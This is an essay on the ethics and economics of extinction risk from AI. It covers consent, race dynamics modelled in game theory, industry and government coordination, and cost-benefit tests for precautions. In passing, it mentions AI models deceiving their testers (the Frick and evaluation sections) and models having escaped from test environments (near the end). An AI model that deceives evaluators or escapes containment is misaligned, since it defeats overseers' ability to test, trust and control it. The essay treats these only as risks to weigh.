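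The developer has more trouble with it because the exchange isn't mutual. A few thousand people create a risk for eight billion who can't create a similar one for them. That alone needn't be decisive, since a hospital's neighbours also accept the danger from its oxygen tanks without keeping tanks of their own, but the hospital treats them in return. The developer would have to show that the people it exposes, including those in countries where its products may arrive late or not at all, can expect to gain enough from AI to more than make up for a 10% risk of death.

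The size of the risk from AI makes it harder to justify by its benefits. Road crashes kill about one in 8,500 US residents each year. A 10% risk of extinction spread over ten years is about one in 95 a year, roughly 90 times as high, so the benefits would have to be far greater than those of cars. They might be, if AI cured most diseases, but companies would also need a reliable way of sharing those benefits, not just a promise to share them later.

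A slower or more careful project might bring most of the same benefits with less danger. If so, the extra risk, much like the drunk driver's, doesn't benefit the people exposed to it. Hansson's condition can therefore allow AI development, but it forbids taking risks to win a race when the winner is the main beneficiary. A company may reply that it is racing to stop a worse one from winning. The strength of that reply depends on whether the company's refusal to race would change the outcome.

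### Before or after we know who is harmed

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an action is wrong if any principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. They compare individuals' objections one at a time and don't let many people's small benefits add up to outweigh one person's death. This makes risky activities hard to justify. If we allow air travel, a falling plane will sooner or later kill somebody on the ground, and that person's objection to dying seems much stronger than any passenger's objection to taking the train.

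One solution is to judge the risk beforehand, when everyone faces only a tiny chance of death. Johann Frick defended this view in 2015 using an example in which a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a disabled leg. The other has a 99.9% chance of protecting each child completely but otherwise gives no protection, so about 1,000 children will die if we use it.

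Before anyone is vaccinated, the second vaccine seems to be in every child's interest, and a parent thinking only of one child could sensibly choose it. But by the end, 1,000 children will have died so that the others could walk normally. Contractualists who judge the choice by this outcome say that when we know somebody will die, we shouldn't discount that person's objection just because we don't yet know who it will be.

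This disagreement matters less for extinction than for vaccines. When a million children face independent risks, some will almost certainly be victims. In the developer's case, there is a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that everybody does. No unlucky minority is harmed for everyone else's benefit, so even someone who prefers to judge the risk afterwards has reason to discount each person's objection to 10% of its full strength. The disagreement still matters for smaller disasters. If AI is nearly certain to cause an accident at some point that kills fifty people, those fifty are in the same position as the 1,000 children.

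Everyone faces the same 10% risk of death, but some people have stronger objections to it than others. A child with 80 years to live would lose eight years on average, and a patient with one year to live would lose about five weeks. The patient may have a stronger objection to a pause, which could take away the only hope of a cure. Nick Bostrom makes a similar point by comparing AI to risky surgery. A contractualist would have to compare the child's objection to the risk with the patient's objection to a pause, and which was stronger would depend on how likely AI was to produce a cure in time.

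Frick adds a test for projects that happen in stages. Each step has to be justifiable to each person when somebody takes it, even if everyone would have agreed to the project at the start. Otherwise a government could hold a fair lottery, force the loser into a fatal medical experiment, and defend this by saying that the scheme had improved everyone's chances before the draw. The test suits AI because developers train one model after another and learn something each time. Suppose a company had good reason to think the whole project was in everyone's interest, but then found that its newest model was deceiving its testers. It would need to justify the next model given what it now knew, even if everyone would have agreed to the project before that discovery.

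### Russian roulette

Stuart Russell puts the complaint about consent bluntly. In February 2026 he told AFP that it was "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, directed the charge at the executives, although Russell's own sentence is about governments. According to Forster, in *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, Russell thinks that the heads of the leading companies understand the danger, but that world leaders have to act because only they can do so collectively.

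The developer's 10% risk is not far from the odds in Russian roulette, where one bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives a 17% chance of death. The developer also imposes its risk on everyone, including itself. Its own exposure makes bad faith less likely, but it doesn't give the developer permission to expose anyone else, just as being in the car doesn't excuse a drunk driver for endangering others.

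The charge is also unfair because the target of Russian roulette gets nothing for surviving, while people who survive the arrival of superintelligence might live longer and be much richer. In a fairer version, the gunman would give the target a medicine if the chamber was empty. Most of us would still want to be asked first, but a very sick person might say yes.

A gunman also knows the odds, while AI developers disagree about theirs. A developer who sincerely puts the risk at one in a billion doesn't think there is a bullet in the gun. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* avoids this problem by addressing only those who believe in the danger. The rule in its title is persuasive, but it is hardest on companies that admit the risk and exempts those that have never thought about it. In negligence cases, courts handle this by asking what a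 reasonable person would have realised, and a rule for AI would probably need the same test. People would then have to agree on how much risk the evidence supports, and so far they haven't.

The complaint about consent doesn't depend entirely on the risk of extinction. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is less worried about AI killing everyone than about people using it to oppress, hurt and kill one another. The victims would not have consented to that either, although in this case the company would supply the AI and other people would use it to do the harm.

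### The people who would take the chance

Defenders of AI development have a strong reply, which is that no policy has everyone's consent, including a pause. If building AI requires unanimous agreement because it affects everybody, so does preventing it, since some people will die of diseases that AI might have cured, and many of them would have accepted the risk. Requiring everyone's permission would give both the child and the dying patient a veto, and no policy would satisfy both.

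A patient can sometimes try an experimental drug at their own risk. Nobody can build a superintelligence that endangers only volunteers, so whoever gets their way imposes a risk on everyone else.

People often resist treating the two sides as equal, since causing a death seems worse than failing to prevent one. In *Risk within reason*, the economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi consider this a common mistake in public policy. They argue that society often gives too much weight to the risks of acting compared with the risks of not acting, and to new technologies whose dangers are hard to estimate. They also warn that people are likely to demand extravagant precautions when someone else pays for them. Similarly, a healthy person who expects little from AI may find it easy to support a pause that deprives a sick person of a life-saving treatment.

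This point has some force even if we think killing is worse than letting die. A government that enforces a pause stops people who were trying to help, which goes beyond failing to help. If police turn back a van carrying medicine to a village, they bear some responsibility for the patients who die waiting.

Even so, police may turn the van back if it has a one-in-ten chance of blowing up the village. The reply shows that a pause needs justifying, but not that the two options are equally bad. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people is 800 million expected deaths, as many as die in about thirteen years. If a pause removed the whole risk, it would have to delay a cure for every cause of death by more than thirteen years to cause more deaths than it prevented among people now alive. If it removed only a small part of the risk, it could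 easily cause more deaths than it prevented.

Unlike extinction, a pause can also be reversed when people learn more, though that won't help anyone who dies before it ends. Zeckhauser and Viscusi object partly to excessive fear of improbable dangers, but a developer who puts the risk at 10% can't call it improbable.

### Could a majority consent for everyone?

Since unanimity is impossible, we might look for a substitute. Legislatures already decide on everyone's behalf how much danger to accept from power stations and how fast people may drive. Fischhoff's *Acceptable Risk* describes the appeal of a legal limit on the risk from hazardous technologies. Companies whose risks were below the limit could operate without worrying further about the people they endanger, and regulators would settle the argument about values once, when they set the limit. If a legislature openly debated the risk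 from superintelligence and voted to accept it, the developer would have a much better answer to Russell than it has now.

The absence of a law against superintelligence doesn't show that people have accepted its risks. Legislators may have failed to act because they were busy, divided or unconvinced that the danger was real. The election of governments that favour AI is also weak evidence of consent, because people choose a candidate for many reasons, and someone who votes for a candidate to get lower taxes hasn't agreed to a 10% chance of extinction.

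Opinion polls at least measure views on AI directly. Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 48% said that AI was "good enough" and that its development should pause to reduce the risks. Another 31% wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits, and the remaining 21% chose neither. Support for a pause was higher among Kamala Harris's 2024 voters (58%) than among Donald Trump's (44%).

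These figures make it very hard to claim that the public has agreed to the risk. They don't show that most Americans want a pause, though, since 48% is just short of half and the margin of error is 2.2 percentage points. Support may also have been unusually high, because the figures come from the week after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when warnings about extinction were all over the news.

Even the 31% who wanted to continue may not have agreed to the risk. In the same poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, and 37% did not. Everyone who wanted to continue could belong to that 37%, so the published totals do not show that anyone saw a serious danger and accepted it for the benefits. Some respondents probably did, but to count them, a pollster would have to ask whether people would accept a stated risk, such as 10%, in return for stated benefits.

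Consent also requires that people understand what they are agreeing to. About half of the respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. People who ignore a warning because they think it is marketing have not accepted the risk it describes.

If a clear majority accepted the risk of extinction from AI, their decision would carry some moral weight. It would carry more than a vote to put a waste dump next to a minority's homes, where most people gain and others suffer. With extinction, the majority would face the same danger as everybody else, so they would have a strong reason to be careful. But the benefits might still be very unequal, and voters who expected to grow rich from AI could accept a risk that did nothing to help their neighbours.

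Russell seems to have something between a majority and unanimity in mind. In a January 2026 Handelsblatt interview, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, he described a demand that artificial general intelligence should wait until it is clear how to make it safe, in a way that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts. He also wanted companies to prove that their systems benefit people. Broad acceptance is a vague standard, but it doesn't let one person block development, and current support for continuing clearly doesn't meet it.

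American adults are about 3% of the world's population, and they can't vote to accept the risks of AI on behalf of people in Nigeria or India, just as a town can't vote to accept the risk of flooding for the villages downstream. An agreement among many governments would come closer to consent, although some of those governments don't consult their own citizens. Children, who have the most years to lose, would still have no vote.

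## What one refusal achieves when others keep building

A passenger who refuses to board a plane gets the whole benefit of that precaution, as does a household that rewires its kitchen. A company that stops building dangerous AI bears most of the cost itself but shares the benefit with eight billion people, including its competitors.

Economists call a benefit like this a public good because nobody can keep others from enjoying it, and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. People are tempted to free ride on public goods, which means enjoying them while leaving others to provide them. When one AI company slows down, its rivals benefit from the extra safety without slowing down themselves, and they face less competition.

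### Five developers

Suppose five developers each have an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.97⁵, or 85.9%, so the total risk is 14.1%. If one developer stops, the risk falls to 11.5%, so the people at that company have reduced their own danger by less than a fifth.

Even that gain assumes nobody reacts. If a less careful rival with a 6% risk takes the company's place, the total risk rises to 16.8%. If nobody takes its place but the other four hurry to win its customers, the gain disappears once their individual risks rise from 3% to about 3.7%. The risks may not be independent either. If all five use similar methods and one hidden flaw in those methods accounts for the whole 3%, one company's refusal doesn't reduce the total risk.

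On the original assumptions, though, the refusal cuts the risk of extinction by 2.7 percentage points, which means about 212 million fewer expected deaths. But the company that bears the burden of refusing receives hardly any of this benefit.

### A prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game

Whether a company gains by slowing down depends partly on its rivals. Take two companies in a market worth 100 units of profit. At equal speed they get 50 each. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other 20. Each company that races also adds a risk of catastrophe, which would leave both with nothing. Company A's expected profit is then:

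| Risk added by each racing company | Both slow down | Only A races | Only B races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 50 | 77.6 | 19.4 | 47.0 |
| 45% | 50 | 44 | 11 | 15.1 |
| 70% | 50 | 24 | 6 | 4.5 |

At 3%, A does better by racing whatever B does. Racing gets A 77.6 rather than 50 if B slows down, and 47.0 rather than 19.4 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 47.0, although each would have got 50 if both had slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down won't hold, because each company gains by breaking it, so they need a rule with penalties.

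At 45%, A prefers to slow down if B does, but to race if B races. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither company wants to cheat, but each has to be confident that the other won't, and reliable inspections might provide enough confidence. At 70%, A should slow down even if B races.

With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when each racing company adds a risk above 37.5%. Few people in the debate put one company's risk that high, so under most estimates, companies that care only about profit face a prisoner's dilemma.

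But executives would lose more than profit in a catastrophe. Suppose they value staying alive at 950 units, whatever happens to the company. A 4% risk is now enough to make slowing down the better choice even if the rival races, assuming a second racing company adds another 4%. If instead the first racing company brings all the danger, because a single superintelligence would settle everyone's fate, A can't make anyone safer by slowing down alone. The same 4% then produces an assurance game, in which A should race if B races and slow down if B slows down. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about which game the companies are playing, because they disagree about whether one racing company brings all the danger.

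### Racing to the precipice

In these games, the companies can only race or slow down. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each of several teams has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.6, it has a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of disaster.

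Only the winner's safety level matters, so the risks don't add up across teams as they did for the five developers. Extra teams change the danger only by affecting who wins and how careful the winner is. The teams also have a level of enmity, which is 0 if they don't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount, its chance of winning goes up by that amount divided by the maximum capability. Winning instead of a rival is worth the safety level times the enmity. The cost is a greater risk of disaster, but the team bears this cost only if it wins, and with *n* equal teams the chance of that is 1 in *n*. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain and the cost balance:

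safety level = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

If the answer is above 1, the teams take every precaution. With more teams, each is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the reward for cutting corners stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

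| Teams | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A higher maximum makes every case safer, because skill counts for more and cutting corners for less. Every case is more dangerous when the teams know more. In the third row, two teams that know nothing take full precautions, but the risk is 42% if they can see each other's progress. A leader who sees that it is far ahead can be careful, while one who sees a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay in front.

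Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it makes the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough. In that case, the teams that take risks are the weak ones, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, halving the enmity between teams improves safety as much as doubling the maximum capability.

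The percentages aren't forecasts, because they come from a model in which complete care makes disaster impossible and complete neglect makes it certain. Nobody knows whether either is true of superintelligence.

### Models and experiments from 2025 and 2026

Each team in the 2013 model chooses its safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the firms risk a disaster whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that research. The firms care only about their profits, which a disaster would end permanently for both.

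Fudenberg and Koh find three cases, which match the rows of the payoff table. If getting ahead of safety research is only slightly dangerous, racing is the only stable outcome. If the danger is intermediate, racing and pacing are both stable, so the firms could end up doing either. If the danger is high, only pacing is stable. Faster safety research and greater concern for future profits both favour pacing.

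They also find that secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, and so has more reason to cheat. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was safer, but the teams in their 2013 model can't respond to what they learn. Knowing that a rival is close behind tempts a team to cut corners, whereas seeing that a rival has kept its promise gives a firm a reason to keep its own. Outside inspectors could check whether companies were keeping to a limit without revealing how advanced their models were, which might reassure firms without tempting them to cut corners.

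In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much one company could achieve alone. Three companies start with AI that can automate the engineering work of building new models, and race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats 75% as the top of a plausible range.

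| What the companies do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three race | 75% |
| One almost stops capability research and two respond | 57% |
| All three accept a delay of up to 12 months | 47% |
| All three almost stop capability research | 6% |

When one company cuts capability research from 50% of its computing power to 0.06%, the other two also cut theirs, but only from 50% to 35%. The first company's cut achieves 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. A one-year delay that binds all three companies does more than one company's near-total halt.

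In Gan's model, three companies race for two reasons. Each considers only a third of the danger it adds, because the other two bear the rest of the loss, and each wants the commercial prize for finishing first. A shared limit removes both reasons. In the model, the companies would slow down just as much if they all published their findings immediately, because none could get ahead. Gan admits that real companies would publish late or withhold some work, and that foreign rivals would also read what they published.

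The results depend heavily on the initial risk of 75%. With an initial risk of 25%, a common rule still reduces it to about 4%, but that is a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. In Gan's model, each company also chooses one level of research and sticks to it, so it can't threaten to speed up again if a rival cheats. This helps explain why voluntary pledges fail in that model, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can sometimes sustain pacing without a government.

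Most of these models have few players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has two equal players, representing the United States and China, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be racing.

Experiments give some evidence of how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game played by language models. In each round, the safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and the unsafe choice by 1.5. The unsafe choice also brings a higher reward in every round, whatever the rival does, but each use raises the company's chance of losing everything at the end. Only the company that took the risk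 can suffer this loss, so the game leaves out free riding. An AI catastrophe would harm careful and careless companies alike, which gives each of them even less reason to be careful.

### "If we don't build it, somebody else will"

Some people conclude that a cautious company should take part in the race. Dario Amodei of Anthropic makes a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic has also argued that a pause by a single company "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider public deliberation that is missing. Downes (2026) quotes this remark in a commentary on Amodei's essay, also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

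In the example of the five developers, the argument works if a careful company with a 1% risk replaces one with a 3% risk, because the total risk falls from 14.1% to 12.4%. If the company joins as a sixth developer instead, the total rises to 15.0%. To offset that increase, it would only have to lower each rival's risk from 3% to 2.8%. But if its presence makes its rivals hurry, it raises their risk as well as adding its own.

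In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) relies mostly on getting rivals to improve, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Amodei also asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. He accepts that this approach works better for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

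Every competitor can argue that if it refused to build, a less careful company would take its place. If five companies each believe this and think they are the most careful, all five will build, and at least four of them are wrong about being the most careful. The argument might still be true of the fifth. But outsiders learn little from hearing a company make it, because a careless company that believed itself careful would make it too.

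Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to compete on safety. He thinks this is a poor bargain because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. He also points out that, as Amodei admits, a company can set an example from second place. That is a good reply to the claim that a careful company has to lead, but it doesn't show that the company should leave the field.

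A company that builds AI only because others do should stop if they all stop, and should support a rule that binds everyone. Anthropic partly meets this test. Amodei has called for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, and says the company helped to pass transparency laws in California and New York. In November 2026 he outlined a US law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. But he also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits. Anthropic would therefore want to keep building, more slowly, even if everyone else were willing to stop. Its case for building depends both on what its rivals would do and on AI being worth the risk when careful people build it.

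There is some evidence that a leader can influence standards. In September Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Later that month six companies signed an accord that included independent audits. Anthropic's example may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the companies signed at the White House amid intense public alarm.

A company that refuses to build sets an example, but the companies least interested in safety are also the least likely to follow it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If each programme independently had a 95%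 chance of holding back, there would be only a 2.5% chance that all 72 did. Most of them probably couldn't afford to build a leading model today, so the real odds are better, but only while building one stays expensive.

### Whom the plane question addresses

What refusing to board achieves depends on who refuses. A citizen who refuses to use AI leaves the five developers' risk at 14.1%. A company that stops building can lower it to 11.5%. If three of the developers are in one country, its government can stop all three and lower the risk to 5.9%, provided that the other two don't speed up or hire the engineers who lost their jobs. Only all the governments concerned, acting together, can bring it to zero.

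The question of whether to board the plane best fits all governments acting together, because only they can escape the danger by refusing, as a passenger can. They would still have to decide whether escaping it was worth giving up the benefits. For a citizen, a more accurate question is whether to support grounding the plane. For a company or a single government, it is whether to be the first to refuse, and the answer depends on how others are likely to respond.

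The plane analogy is imperfect even for governments. A passenger can simply decide not to board, while governments have to negotiate with each other and then check that nobody is secretly building AI.

Some household precautions also depend on what other people do. A homeowner who builds in brick gets no reward for protecting the neighbours, and is still in danger from their wooden houses. After the Great Fire of 1666, Parliament required Londoners to rebuild in brick or stone. Vaccination makes a child safer and less likely to infect others, so parents may be tempted to skip it once nearly everybody else has had it. England made smallpox vaccination compulsory for infants in 1853.

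Fire codes and compulsory vaccination are better models for AI policy than a homeowner's insurance, because they show that sensible people accept a rule for everyone when deciding separately would leave them all less safe. Such a rule is harder to make work for AI. A town can stop measles from spreading widely even if about one person in twenty is unvaccinated, but a single developer may be enough to cause an AI catastrophe. There is also no authority that can bind every country in the way Parliament could make all Londoners build in brick.

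### Where coordination stands

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. They can't simply agree among themselves to slow down, because competition law limits what rivals may arrange. Amodei wrote that some of the most useful forms of coordination would need government support.

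At the end of the month, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) put their names to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast they build. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

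In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race at all, because each company would gain as much as before from speeding up. Audits could still lower the risk by making companies put more into safety. But if all three companies in the model spent 25% of their computing power on safety research instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%, partly because they would also race faster.

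There is less to report between governments. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help each side learn what has gone wrong in the other's laboratories, but it wouldn't commit either to restraint.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

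- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had found "significant limitations" in current safety methods. The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

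The compact is still a proposal, and its four aims don't include a limit on the pace of development. But reporting and independent checks could make a later limit easier to enforce, since governments can't rely on an agreement unless they can see whether others are keeping it.

Britain is seeking this agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although some in Parliament want stronger rules at home. A British law alone would leave most leading developers free to keep building. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead the effort but needs the United States and China to join. If either stayed out, its companies could continue, and the countries that had signed would be in much the same position as a company that stops alone.

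## Cheap precautions and costly ones

Even if governments agreed on a common rule for AI, they would still have to decide how strict to make it. Everyday prudence is easiest to see in precautions that take very little money or effort. Drivers don't look up the accident rate before they fasten a seat belt, and few people who buy a smoke alarm could say how often houses burn down.

People don't need to know the exact odds of a fire or crash to justify a smoke alarm or a seat belt. It is almost enough to know that fires and crashes happen and that the devices work, because even a tiny reduction in risk justifies using them. At the $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a life, a $20 smoke alarm is worth buying if it lowers the owner's chance of dying by at least one in 500,000 over all the years it lasts. If fastening a seat belt takes three seconds, worth about two and a half cents,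 it is worthwhile on any trip where it lowers the risk of death by at least one in 400 million.

Advocates of AI safety often argue similarly that if a risk isn't negligible, there is a duty to act. That argument works for measures about as cheap as a smoke alarm, but a pause in AI development would cost much more.

### The break-even test

A precaution is worth taking if

reduction in probability × loss > cost

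Refusing to board the plane passes this test easily because it cuts the passenger's risk from 10% to zero. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $1 million. If missing the trip costs $2,000, the benefit is 500 times the cost, so the passenger could have badly overestimated the danger and still be right to stay at home.

An AI measure might only cut the risk from 10% to 9%, whereas a passenger who stays at home avoids the full 10%. An advocate who multiplies the loss by 10% therefore exaggerates the measure's benefit tenfold. One percentage point is still worth $34 trillion to Americans as a whole, so a small reduction can justify a very high price if the measure achieves it. A passenger who stays at home can be sure of not dying in the crash, but nobody can observe whether a new law has lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

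### A ladder of measures

The test gives different results for different policies. The costs below are illustrative round numbers, not estimates. The last column shows how far each measure would have to lower the probability of extinction to be worth its cost. That calculation counts only American lives, which are worth $3.4 quadrillion in total at the official rate.

| Measure | Assumed cost to the US | Reduction needed |
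|---|---|---|
| More research funding | $1 billion | 1 in 3.4 million |
| Outside evaluation of AI systems | $10 billion | 1 in 340,000 |
| Licensing of developers | $100 billion | 1 in 34,000 |
| A one-year pause | $1 trillion | 1 in 3,400 |
| An indefinite ban | $30 trillion (5% of GDP for 20 years) | 1 in 113 |

No measure can remove more risk than there is. At these prices, someone who puts the risk at one in 100,000 should reject licensing and every more expensive measure, but could support research that removed a thirtieth of the danger. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, a pause would have to remove about a thirteenth of the risk to be worth its price, and the ban wouldn't be worth its price even if it removed all of the risk. At 10%, the ban would only have to remove about an eleventh. All of these probabilities are "not negligible", so we can't decide which measures to adopt on that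 basis alone.

The required reductions in risk look small, even for a pause, but hardly anyone knows what the measures would achieve. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how much protection a given amount of safety research provides. Charles Jones also had to make an assumption about this in his model of safety spending.

Outside evaluation is also like a smoke alarm in that it protects people only if someone acts on the warning. If an evaluator finds that a model can deceive its testers, nobody is safer unless the company or a regulator then holds the model back. Doing so can be expensive, so a cheap evaluation is worth buying only if someone is willing to bear that expense. Licensing partly solves this problem by giving an official the power to refuse a license, though the official still has to use that power.

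### Big bang, low bar

Some advocates of AI safety argue only for attention and research. Price (2023) sums up one such argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar*: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was answering an editorial in which the journal Nature told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price replied that leading scientists in the field were worried, and that Nature could not have had the expertise to dismiss their concerns with enough certainty.

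One of Price's examples is a ship's captain who is warned about icebergs and doesn't slow down. Another is the space shuttle Challenger. Six months before the launch, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, told managers that the seals could cause a catastrophe. On the eve of the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, but after a NASA official asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?", they gave way to NASA.

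In both cases the precaution was only a short delay. The captain would have arrived a little late, and NASA could have waited for warmer weather. The official's sarcastic question greatly exaggerated the delay the engineers wanted, presumably because a long delay is easier to refuse. The examples show how foolish it is to ignore experts when following their advice requires so little. They are much weaker evidence for a precaution that would cost a trillion dollars.

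Price uses the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between fields that tolerate false alarms and fields that tolerate misses. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is so dangerous, while criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting the innocent is so bad. Price concludes that people who want to set aside the risk from AI should carry the heavier burden of proof. That seems right for the decision to investigate. But emergency doctors, who order tests for anyone with chest pain, still want to see the results before they operate. An unnecessary ban on AI could do far more harm than an unnecessary study.

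Price mostly keeps to the modest conclusion, but at one point suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. Under that limit, someone who thought the risk was one in a million would have to oppose building AI. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on the benefits of taking it, which the slogan leaves out.

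### Chappell's 1%

The philosopher Richard Chappell makes a similarly modest argument in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, from January 2026:

1. Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later, and there is at least a 1% chance that it will do so within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would survive for long afterwards.
3. Even if progress is slower, people could gradually lose their power to AI.
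4. We should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment.
5. So AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures.

Chappell says in a footnote that the form of those measures needs further discussion, and that the argument is aimed at people who don't think AI safety is worth discussing at all.

The 1% is the chance of superintelligence, not of catastrophe. If "can't be confident" means a 10% chance that humanity wouldn't survive superintelligence, the overall risk is one in 1,000. At the prices in the table, research, evaluation or licensing would be justified if it removed even a thirtieth of that risk. A one-year pause would have to remove nearly a third of it, and the ban wouldn't be justified even if it removed all of it. Chappell is right to leave the choice of measures open, because the premises support some much better than others.

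One commenter denied that the chance was as high as 1%. The commenter argued that most decades have a far smaller chance of producing superintelligence, and that language models are on the wrong path because they can't identify the abilities they lack and learn them efficiently. The commenter added that Ada Lovelace was already trying to calm excitement about thinking machines in 1843, a century before the first general-purpose electronic computer.

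Chappell replied that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade of extraordinary progress than in one picked at random, and that giving it a 1% chance is very different from predicting it. Another commenter assumed a 25% chance over the next hundred years, or 2.5% a decade if spread evenly, and thought even a fifth of that was worth worrying about. Events since January also support Chappell. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that in November the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models contribute nothing to building better AI.

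The same critic's better objection was that nobody can do useful safety research on a technology that doesn't exist. If so, funding the research fails the test however large the risk is, because the research wouldn't reduce that risk. Chappell admitted to not knowing enough about safety research to answer. The objection is weaker now that models have escaped from test environments, because researchers can study those escapes and try to prevent more. But it is still unclear whether their findings would apply to a superintelligence.

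#### Supporting safety work without expecting doom

People can support safety research and still expect things to go well. Someone who puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 3% thinks humanity will almost certainly survive, just as most people who buy smoke alarms don't expect their home to burn down.

How much a precaution is worth depends on how much of the risk it removes. Supporters sometimes argue that if humanity's survival is worth $1 quadrillion, a risk of one in 1,000 justifies spending $1 trillion, but this is true only if the spending removes the entire risk. If it removes a tenth, it is worth at most $100 billion, which is still hundreds of times what the world spends on AI safety.

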